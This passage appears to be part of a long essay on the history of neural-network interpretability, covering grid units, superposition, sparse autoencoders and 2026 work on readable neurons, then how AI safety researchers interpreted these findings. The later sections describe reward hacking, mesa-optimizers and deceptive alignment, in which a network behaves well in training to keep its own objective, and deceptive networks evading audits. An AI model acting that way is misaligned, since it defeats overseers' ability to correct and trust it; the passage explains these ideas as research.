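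Whether the networks use their grid units is also unsettled. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the units with the highest grid scores, position tracking became much worse, while removing the lowest-scoring units did little harm. But Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies of similar networks that could track position without their grid units. Those networks seemed to rely on units with band-shaped maps instead.

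### Varying the designer's choices

Whether these grids were unplanned depends on the network and on whether "unplanned" means not specified, not looked for or surprising. Cueva and Wei's target coordinates contain no repeating pattern, so their objective did not specify a grid. A target with a surround comes much closer to specifying one, since it favours a particular wavelength. This resembles Verschure's objection that NETtalk's targets already separated vowels from consonants. All the modellers also knew what grid cells look like, so they could recognise a setting that produced them and keep it.

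In the McGovern Institute's article, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris contrasts this kind of "postdiction" with prediction. Networks have so many adjustable parts that reproducing a known result is not very surprising. A stronger test would be to train a network first and then check the brain for whatever the network learned.

Schaeffer and colleagues' work suggests a test for any claim that a structure arises from a task. Researchers should vary the choices the task leaves open, such as the target encoding, activation function and dropout rate, and keep only the networks that still perform well. They should then count how many of these contain the structure, using a threshold fixed in advance and a control such as blurred noise. They should also report the failures and break the results down by choice, because the overall rate mostly reflects which settings they tried.

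Repeating the training with new random weights does not show whether a structure depends on the modeller's other choices. DeepMind's 100 retrained networks all had grid-like units, but they also shared the same targets and dropout. The replications of the sentiment neuron have the same limitation. The evidence for object units in scene networks is broader, since these units appeared in several network designs and changed with the training task.

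## Whether single units or combinations of units carry concepts

An older dispute than the one over grid cells concerns where to look for concepts in a trained network. Many of the best-known findings, such as the units for lamps, sentiment and Spider-Man, rest on the assumption that single units are a natural place to look. If a random combination of units looked just as meaningful, finding a lamp unit would reveal little about how the network works.

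In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-authors reported that random combinations of units in an image network looked just as meaningful as single units. They collected the pictures that most strongly activated a single unit, then did the same for a *random direction*, which gives every unit in the layer a random weight. Within each set, the pictures seemed to share themes. The team concluded that meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and not in its individual units.

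That comparison depended on people looking for a theme in a few top pictures. Themes are easy to find that way because an image network gives similar pictures similar activations, so the pictures furthest along almost any direction will have something in common.

### Rotating a layer

In 2017, Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to compare how many concepts matched a layer's individual units with how many matched random directions in the same layer.

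Two made-up units show how the test works. One has an activation of 1 for a lamp and the other has an activation of 1 for a bed, so a lamp gives (1, 0) and a bed gives (0, 1). Rotating both points by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second number is now the same for lamps and beds, so it detects neither. But the network has lost nothing, because the next layer can reverse the rotation before doing its usual work. If f(x) stands for the layer's activations on a picture x, g for the rest of the network, Q for the rotation and Qᵀ for its reverse, then

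g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to name scenes. The number of distinct concepts their method found fell by 80 per cent. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the rotation increased. If most directions were equally meaningful, rotation would have changed which concepts the method found but not how many.

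So the units of this layer are special directions, at least for concepts that people had labelled. A likely reason is that the network sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, much as Hinton's family-tree network applies its S-shaped curve to each unit. The rotated network gives exactly the same answers as the original, so accuracy does not require readable units. The test compared units only with random combinations, so a carefully chosen combination might still carry a concept better than any single unit.

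### Selective units and memorisation

A unit that is easy to interpret may still matter little to the network. In 2018 Ari Morcos and co-authors at DeepMind examined whether networks that do well on new pictures depend on selective units. They trained some networks on pictures with random labels, which a network can only memorise, and then removed units at random. Accuracy fell sooner in the networks that had memorised more. Among networks trained on correct labels, those that did better on new pictures also lost less accuracy when units were removed.

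The team measured a unit's selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and r is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. Removing highly selective units did no more damage on average than removing unselective ones. Morcos and co-authors warned that researchers who focus on selective units may be misled about how a network works.

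This is a fair warning about overall accuracy, but it applies less to object units such as the bed unit, whose removal mainly reduced accuracy on a few scenes. The measure is also based only on the classes that the network has to name. A unit that responds to trees would score low in a scene network, because many kinds of scene contain trees.

### The cat-and-car unit

Some units respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call these units *polysemantic*, and they fit neither side's account well. InceptionV1, the Google image network also called GoogLeNet, has a unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a unit is active is not enough to tell which of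 these things the network has detected.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units and letting the combinations overlap. For example, two units can store three concepts by giving them directions 120 degrees apart:

- cat = (1, 0)
- car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's numbers, adding the results and setting negative totals to zero. If only a cat is present, the activations are (1, 0). The totals are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, so the layer outputs 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If a cat and a car are present, the activations add to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out and the layer outputs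 0 for all three.

The scheme therefore works only if the concepts are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually absent. If each appears independently in 1 per cent of pictures, two or more appear together in only about 1 per cent of the pictures that contain any of them. The network makes errors in these rare cases, but it can store an extra concept. Both units are harder for researchers to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one concept. The second unit's activation, for instance, rises for cars and falls for boats.

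Bricken and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic in which small networks developed superposition during training when the useful concepts were sparse. But polysemantic units can also form without superposition. If a network has few concepts but the concepts lie along directions between the units, as in the rotated layer, every unit will respond to several of them.

A mixed unit can also directly lower prediction error. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a network has one unit that is either on or off. Four situations, A to D, are equally common, and each has its own correct next word. If the unit turns on only for A, the network predicts A's word with certainty and otherwise splits its probability equally among three words. The average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit turns on for both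 A and B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic unit.

### Trained decompositions

If superposition hides the concepts, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. Bricken and colleagues did this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to describe the activations of the first. It approximates each list of activations x as

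x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus an L1 penalty on the f values, which keeps most of them at zero. The team applied the autoencoder to a language model with a single layer of 512 units, using 8 billion lists of activations, and learned between 512 and 131,072 directions. Many of the directions were easier to interpret than the units.

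Individual units were much harder to interpret. The median unit in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project from the same year, about 1.7 per cent of a language model's units counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

Decompositions have faults too, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The approximation leaves out part of the original activations, and nobody can interpret the remainder. One concept may split into several learned directions, and some learned directions are also polysemantic. Following a network through training takes extra computing, because the decomposition has to change as the network does.

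### The reversal of 2026

Nick Cammarata, who helped to present the cat-and-car unit and the case for superposition while at OpenAI, now thinks the evidence was misread. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) attributes the confusion in InceptionV1 to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that have since become common, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the units in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

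Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The units in smaller versions covered broader concepts, so that one car unit responded to many types of car. If a shortage of units forced unrelated concepts together, the small networks should have had the most confusing units.

Cammarata now believes that the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If so, plain V shapes should also activate the unit, and covering the V in a picture of a cat should reduce its activation.

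The best-known example of superposition in a real network also came from InceptionV1, where a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a set of dog units. Cammarata and Chris Olah concluded in 2019 that the network was storing the car signal in a combination of those units so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination, and knows of no other published example.

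Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, roughly 90 per cent of *neuron poles* have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one side of a neuron's range, so a neuron that can be strongly positive or strongly negative has two.

Counting poles instead of whole units makes units look more selective. In the example with cats, cars and boats, three of the four poles respond to a single concept, although the two units store three concepts. Counting this way is reasonable if later layers treat the two sides differently, but it means that the 90 per cent figure does not directly contradict older figures for whole units. Cammarata warns that the estimate is preliminary and depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

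Weak activations often reveal what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*, in which a unit first detects one thing and later comes to detect related things as well. One unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who hadn't seen how the unit developed might well think its triggers were unrelated.

### What a unit does, as well as what triggers it

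A month later, Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The measurements come from a newer Qwen model, a *mixture of experts*. Its layers contain many groups of units, called experts, and a component called a router selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

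They first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the selected experts' activations to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This partly eases a concern from the studies of image networks, where examples of a unit's most extreme responses did little to help people understand slightly weaker ones. Failing to explain weak activations matters less if they have little effect. However, the average could hide larger increases in error on rare kinds of text.

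For each unit, Tigges and colleagues then looked at which earlier units had caused it to fire and which later units used its output, and grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most units had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the unit's effect. A unit for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" end alike. The team acknowledges that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

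Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each unit, and the team tested how well it predicted the unit's behaviour. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a unit would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison because random text seldom contains what a given unit responds to. In a harder test, the team removed a unit and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

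In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focus on what a unit contributes. Each unit in a transformer multiplies its own fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the running vector for each token. One unit in Meta's Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit looks polysemantic when judged by its triggers, but its effect is the same in both cases. An automatic description based on its triggers did not mention "John".

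Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. To read a unit's vector, they used the *J-lens*, which measures how small changes inside a model affect its output and averages these effects over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and offer an improved version of the lens. The 1 per cent figure therefore depends partly on how well the lens works.

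*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that single units, chosen for what activates them and what effects they have, usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. The units were about as good as trained methods at steering what a model wrote.

### How many units a task needs

Arora and colleagues asked how many units a model needs for a given task. They had an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked the units by estimated effect on the choice and kept the highest-ranked ones as a *circuit*. A circuit is good if the model still prefers the right verb when every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, and loses that preference when the units inside are fixed instead.

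About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 units were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many learned directions. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, partly because researchers had measured the layer's output after its outgoing weights had mixed the units. Circuits made from those mixed values were about 100 times as large as circuits made from the units themselves. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between units and autoencoders by using a better method to estimate each unit's effect.

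Like the rotation in Network Dissection, the mixing preserved the information but made it much harder to read by combining it without regard to individual units.

### Objections

Readable units do not make a readable model if there are too many of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many units each had to keep per token for its prediction error to rise by no more than the 2.9 per cent in Goodfire's test. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of units needed rose in every family of ordinary models, those without experts:

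| Family | Model sizes, weights | Units needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures suggest that nobody could follow all of a large model's computation on a single token by reading its units one at a time, even if each unit had one main function. The figures do not test whether each unit does. Explaining how a model makes one narrow choice, such as between "is" and "are", is far more manageable.

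inneratom-ai also questions how general Goodfire's results are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the units looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens they received. A simple clustering program that sorted the tokens made them look almost as selective. The model that Goodfire tested routes tokens differently, so the same may not be true there.

The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers most need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing units on gibberish, invented patterns and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones illustrates the risk of testing only on familiar cases, since ordinary games would hardly have revealed the fault.

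Other researchers doubt the optimism of Cammarata's essay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata agrees that it is still an open question how much combinations of units matter.

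Clean units also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. In the Llama model that Arora and colleagues studied, more than 450,000 units add their vectors to a running vector of only 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 vectors of that length can be at right angles to one another, so the units' contributions have to overlap. Even if every unit had exactly one function, researchers might still need learned directions to read the running vector.

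### One job per unit, several units per concept

The dispute has often combined the claim that a unit represents only one concept with the claim that a concept is represented by only one unit, but one can be true without the other. Six units in Zhou and colleagues' scene network clearly detect lamps, so none of them is the only lamp unit. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those units represented related concepts.

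The rotation test and the 2026 measurements make the early single-unit discoveries seem more credible than Szegedy's result suggested. Donnelly and Roegiest refuted OpenAI's stronger claim that one unit held nearly all of its network's information about sentiment, and neither the test nor the measurements change that.

Whether to look for a unit or a direction also depends on the part of the network. Word2vec uses its vectors only through their dot products, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. Training therefore doesn't favor storing gender in any single number, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had to calculate a direction. The running vector in a transformer is similar, which may be why researchers found sentiment there as a direction, although in an LSTM it had appeared in a single unit with its own gates.

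Early researchers mostly published their clearest units, and the messier ones may deserve another look. If Cammarata is right, many of the CLIP units that seemed to respond to several unrelated things developed from a single function. Researchers could test this by retraining CLIP, saving copies during training, and checking whether such units respond to one thing at first and to related things later.

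## What AI safety researchers made of these findings at the time

Most researchers who found unplanned structure wanted to build better networks or to explain the ones they had. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, used the same results to consider what much more capable networks might learn and whether anyone would be able to check.

### A research agenda from 2016

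*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems about accidents with AI systems, using an imaginary cleaning robot as the main example. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. The paper does not mention word vectors or object detectors that form without labels, and it predates OpenAI's discovery of the sentiment neuron.

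"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, cites two of these findings in a one-line entry on transparency, in a list of related topics near the end. One is the paper in which Yosinski and colleagues found a face detector in a network with no "face" class, and the other is the Google post showing dumbbells with arms attached. The paper also cites Szegedy's 2013 paper, but for the small changes that make image networks fail, not for its claim about random directions. Olah, one of the co-authors, had also co-written the Google post, so the team knew of these results, but it classed transparency as a topic related to accident prevention rather than part of it.

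One example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* involves unplanned structure, though not in a neural network. Researchers had used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs so far, to produce a circuit that keeps time. The circuit turned out to be a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a relative of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. An objective defines a good result but not how the system should reach it, which is also why unplanned structure forms in a neural network's hidden units.

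### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of progress

The agenda lists Go among several areas of rapid progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about AI risk for years, drew larger conclusions from the progress in Go. He and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky believed a better basic design could bring large, sudden gains, while Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies.

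Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program used a single network with no hand-made features, and it surpassed human players after three days of self-play. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being far too weak to beat a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky had mostly argued that AI systems would advance this quickly by improving themselves, but in this case people had simplified and improved the design. He admitted that he would not have predicted this and had lost money betting against it.

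Hanson had answered an earlier version of the argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that a single innovation can transform a single product, but that nations grow more steadily than firms because they combine so many activities. He compared a Go program to an ordinary product, and an AI system able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy to a nation. He therefore thought a sudden gain in Go was little evidence about broad AI. He said that changing his mind would take a dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI program advance in larger and more general jumps than other software.

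After the 2017 post, Hanson added that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. One reader objected that neural networks had also transformed image recognition and Atari games, so AlphaGo Zero looked like part of a pattern. Another suggested that data showing AI systems gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex would favour Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's.

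Both men argued from the program's strength, its simplicity and the time it took to build or train, not from anything found inside its network. This matters for Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and so seemed to confirm that "our accumulated skills are crap". The program rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people play, so much of the human knowledge was evidently sound, even though the program didn't need to be given it. Its speed is still impressive, since it found in weeks what had taken people centuries.

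In hindsight, Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to the truth about simplicity. Networks of fairly uniform design have gained broad abilities largely through more data and computing power, which is roughly what the reader's test required. Yudkowsky later said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity this had needed. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long. Yudkowsky also came to think that AI could surpass humans in some respects without improving itself, which made a period of powerful but not overwhelming AI seem more plausible to him. It is still unclear whether one project could outgrow everyone else.

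The size of AlphaGo's jump is also open to doubt. In a 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the safety researcher Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating it, and asked whether the arrival of neural networks would be noticeable in a graph of chess programs' strength over time. No one knew in 2017 that a player could use rings of stones to defeat such strong Go programs.

### Learned algorithms with aims of their own

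A faster route to capable AI would be more worrying if training could produce systems with the wrong goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explained how this might happen even with the right training objective. They define an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well on the training objective. The network it produces might also be an optimizer, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective could differ from the training objective.

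Training selects networks by their outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same outputs. Suppose a program learns to reach the door in a set of mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere, a program with the second objective would skilfully navigate to the red object instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the learned objective to the training objective the *inner alignment problem*.

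They also offer a simple model of why training might produce a search at all. An environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training can supply P bits of selection in total, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. If it tunes behaviour directly, it has to divide those bits among the N situations. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation. The total for each situation is then

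(P − f(x))/N + x

If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², both made-up values, then with 10 kinds of situation the total is highest when x is 5, and the search contributes 5 of 102.5 bits. With 40 kinds, the best x is 20, and the search contributes 20 of 35 bits. Varied tasks therefore favour learned search, though Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

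The most worrying case in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) is a network that behaves well in training only to protect its own objective. The paper gives the example of a program that is trained to reach corner A of a grid but learns the objective of reaching corner B as often as possible. It runs twice in training and three times afterwards. If it goes to B in training, the training procedure corrects its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its objective and can reach B three times. To follow this strategy, called *deceptive alignment*, a network must have an objective that extends beyond its next weight update, have some model of what the training rewards, and expect the training to end.

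This argument does not rest on the discoveries about learned structure. The paper does not mention word vectors, emergent detectors or the sentiment neuron, and its paragraph on interpretability cites no work. Hubinger and colleagues explain that they argued from theory because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems, and that existing tools would have had great difficulty identifying one. The closest real examples they give are networks trained on many varied tasks, which appeared to have learned their own learning procedure.

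The earlier discoveries support only part of the argument. They show that training often builds structure nobody specified, but nearly all of that structure consists of features. A sentiment unit carries information and can change what a network writes, but it does not compare plans, so finding such features is weak evidence that networks also learn aims.

Games offered a more direct test of whether networks learn to search. AlphaZero's designers had written its search by hand, and Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network trained to play chess well without such a search would plausibly have to learn something like one. Researchers later found look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero's network, which partly supports this, but their experiments do not show that the network runs a general search or has any aim other than playing chess well.

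### Olah's case for reading networks

Chris Olah, who had helped create DeepDream and feature visualization, saw more reason for hope. Evan Hubinger described Olah's position in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, posted in November 2019, but warned that he was giving his own interpretation of it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

Olah's main hope was that developers would audit a network before releasing it, and would discard it and train another if it had learned something dangerous. His team at OpenAI was using a game to measure its progress. One researcher altered a network, for example so that it labeled pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another had to work out the change by studying the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. Hubinger added that auditing would work less well on a network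 that actively deceived the inspectors' tools, as a deceptively aligned one might.

Researchers who understood why networks work could also design them deliberately, instead of trying many changes and keeping what helps. Olah compared this trial and error to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who had seen only such bridges might not realise what could go wrong with a larger one. Researchers could even make inspection part of training, by rewarding a network for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer. In 2018, however, Olah and his co-authors had warned that this might teach a network merely to look right to the people inspecting it.

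The most unusual proposal was *microscope AI*, in which people would train a network to predict, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, so the AI system would never need to act in the world. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would let users examine the linguistic knowledge inside it instead of giving them translations. Tshitoyan and colleagues had done something similar four months earlier, when they used word vectors to suggest materials worth studying. Olah doubted that microscope AI could compete with AI systems that act, and put more hope in auditing and deliberate design.

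All these plans require networks that people can read. Olah believed that with enough effort, researchers could translate an entire network into something like computer code, even if the result were as long as the core of the Linux operating system. He also expected readability to fall, rise and fall again as networks improved:

- The simplest models are easy to read.
- Somewhat stronger ones are confusing, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes.
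- Still stronger ones have clearer concepts, up to about human level.
- Beyond that, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien to people.

As an example of the rise, he said that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had reached a similar view without knowing Olah's. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he put the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at very roughly 90 per cent, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. He was optimistic partly because he thought AI systems would probably become easier to understand as they came to use the same concepts as people.

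A comparison of two image networks is weak evidence for a general curve. One reviewer of Hubinger's post also objected that a network can use human concepts without making them easy to find, just as neuroscientists struggle to find a person's concepts in the brain's wiring. The reviewer doubted that inspecting every unit and weight by hand would work for much larger networks. Olah had already acknowledged, in a comment on the post, that his methods might fail on other kinds of network, but he recalled that in 2013 nobody had expected so much progress even on image networks.

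Later evidence counts against the rising part of the curve. Zimmermann and colleagues found that newer, more accurate image networks were no easier for people to understand than InceptionV1. Cammarata reported that small networks had broader but not more muddled concepts than large ones, which contradicts Olah's explanation that confusion comes from a lack of capacity. But Cammarata's results support Olah's more basic belief that most units have a meaning that patient work can uncover.

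Olah's expectations about alien concepts have held up better. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve, he guessed that it had concepts human players lacked, and hoped that people could learn them with enough effort. Four years later, Schut and colleagues had some success teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. Their work is also one of the clearest examples of people using a network as a microscope.

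Attempts to use such findings to design better networks had mixed results. Zeiler and Fergus had already improved an image network in 2013 after seeing flaws in its first-layer filters. Olah himself gave a less encouraging example. His team noticed that InceptionV1's units for curved surfaces form together in one place, which suggested adding more units there. Meanwhile, someone else added layers almost at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

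Work on CLIP gave some support to the idea of auditing networks, because a unit that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$" helped researchers predict a failure. But they were exploring the network and could not tell how many other faults they had missed. Olah's team wanted auditing to catch problems reliably.

### Whether networks converge on human concepts

Shah and Olah both expected strong networks to share many of people's concepts, and John Wentworth tried to explain why they would. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (August 2020) starts from the finding that many networks have a unit, a channel or a direction that responds to trees. Accurate prediction doesn't require such a feature, because a perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict how the forest behaves even though no single number in it would represent a tree.

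Wentworth answers that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. To an observer across a field, the exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference, because the motion of the air in between drowns out its effects, but the tree's height and species still matter. A system with limited capacity can predict better if it keeps such summaries and drops the rest. Different networks and people should therefore arrive at many of the same concepts.

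The hopeful part of the argument is that the same may hold for human values. Wentworth gave about a 70 per cent chance that many kinds of system trained to predict the world would represent human values in some simple way. A second stage of training could then use that representation. People's feedback on an AI system is only a rough guide to what they want, but it might be easier for a network to reuse its existing model of human values than to model how people produced the feedback.

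This works only if the feedback is good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the network to learn its particular errors. Wentworth conceded that feedback meeting both conditions might not exist. He gave the second stage a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success if the simple representation did form. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14 per cent, and he put the chance of the whole path succeeding at about 10 per cent.

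Wentworth thought the most likely failure was that people would select systems that only appeared to do what they wanted. One commenter was more worried about hidden objectives of the kind Hubinger and colleagues had described.

By 2020, researchers already had evidence for and against the claim about convergence. Units for trees had formed in Bau and colleagues' image generator without any labels, and NETtalk had grouped sounds in much the same way each time it was retrained. But learned concepts varied with the task, and Network Dissection would have missed any concept that people had not already labelled. The representation of trees was also less simple than Wentworth's argument suggests, since the generator still produced many trees without its 20 best tree units.

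Values are also harder to work with than trees because a direction that tracks what people call good could contain their prejudices. Caliskan and colleagues had already found racial prejudice in word vectors trained on ordinary text. Wentworth later said that the things people care about are probably natural abstractions, but that he was less certain whether human values are.

In 2021, McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts in AlphaZero. This is among the best evidence for convergence, because the program had no human games to copy. KataGo's misjudgement of rings shows that a network's concept can match the human one in ordinary cases and still fail in rare ones. An AI system that relied on its own concept of human values would need that concept to hold in unfamiliar situations too.

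### Reactions to CLIP's units

By March 2021, when OpenAI's researchers described CLIP's units, some people concerned about AI risk saw this kind of research as part of their field. The forum post *Transparency and AGI safety*, for example, reviewed the progress of Olah's team and discussed why people who care about the long-term future should take an interest in its work.

The first reactions to the article on CLIP were brief. Gwern listed it first among the AI links in the Gwern.net newsletter *March 2021 News* (2021), noted the errors caused by written labels, and asked whether there was anything CLIP couldn't do. A forum reader admired the synthetic pictures of faces and poses and joked about the labels. Another reader, who shared the article on a forum for safety research, found the units "scarily close" to a network that understands abstract concepts, and therefore to AGI.

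The alarm was understandable, because OpenAI itself had described the units as a simple explanation for CLIP's versatility. But handwritten labels could fool CLIP, which was a reason for doubt because it showed that a network can respond to both a thing and its name without reliably telling them apart. The units also revealed little new about CLIP's overall capability, because OpenAI had already published its test results in January. They revealed more about particular associations, such as CLIP's association of Islam with terrorism.

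The worried reader added that the units should not be very surprising after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and DALL-E, its program for making pictures from written descriptions. People had discovered what those two systems could do by prompting them and looking at the results, without examining any units.

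## From unexpected features to unexpected abilities

The early findings were mostly features that researchers saw by looking inside a network. The surprises in large language models are more often abilities, which people discover by prompting the model and reading its replies. A model's design doesn't reveal all of its abilities, so even its makers have to test it to learn what it can do. This is the *capability-discovery problem*. Whether the early findings foreshadowed it is partly a historical question, because two of the researchers behind the sentiment neuron, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, went on to build GPT and GPT-2.

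### From the sentiment neuron to GPT

When OpenAI announced the sentiment neuron in 2017, it thought that certain large networks would generally learn such concepts if trained to predict the next step of their input.

GPT, which followed in 2018, is a transformer that learned to predict the next piece of text in more than 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI wrote that it had developed the approach "following our sentiment neuron work", which had shown that training without labels can produce surprisingly informative features. It also credited several methods from other groups. OpenAI carried over the training method from the sentiment neuron work, but the papers on GPT and GPT-2 do not examine single units.

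The company intended to train GPT further on labelled examples of each task, and after this step it set records on 9 of 12 tasks. But Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, also tested GPT without the extra step. They suspected that it had already learned to do many of the tasks, because doing them helps to predict text. Each test turned a task into a prediction:

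- To judge a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether GPT gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative".
- To answer a multiple-choice question, they picked the answer to which GPT gave the highest average log-probability.
- To work out what a pronoun referred to, they replaced it with each candidate in turn and kept the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

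An untrained network did no better than chance, and scores rose steadily during training. They were often still low, however, and on question answering GPT scored below a simple method that matches words in a sliding window.

The review test used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, as the 2017 study had. The method of adding "very" classified about 80 per cent of sentences correctly, compared with 91.8 per cent for the 2017 probe, but it needed neither the network's internal values nor labelled sentences.

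### What GPT-2 could do without being taught

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained a larger transformer, GPT-2, on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It has 1.5 billion weights. Training minimised

−Σ log P(word | all the words before it)

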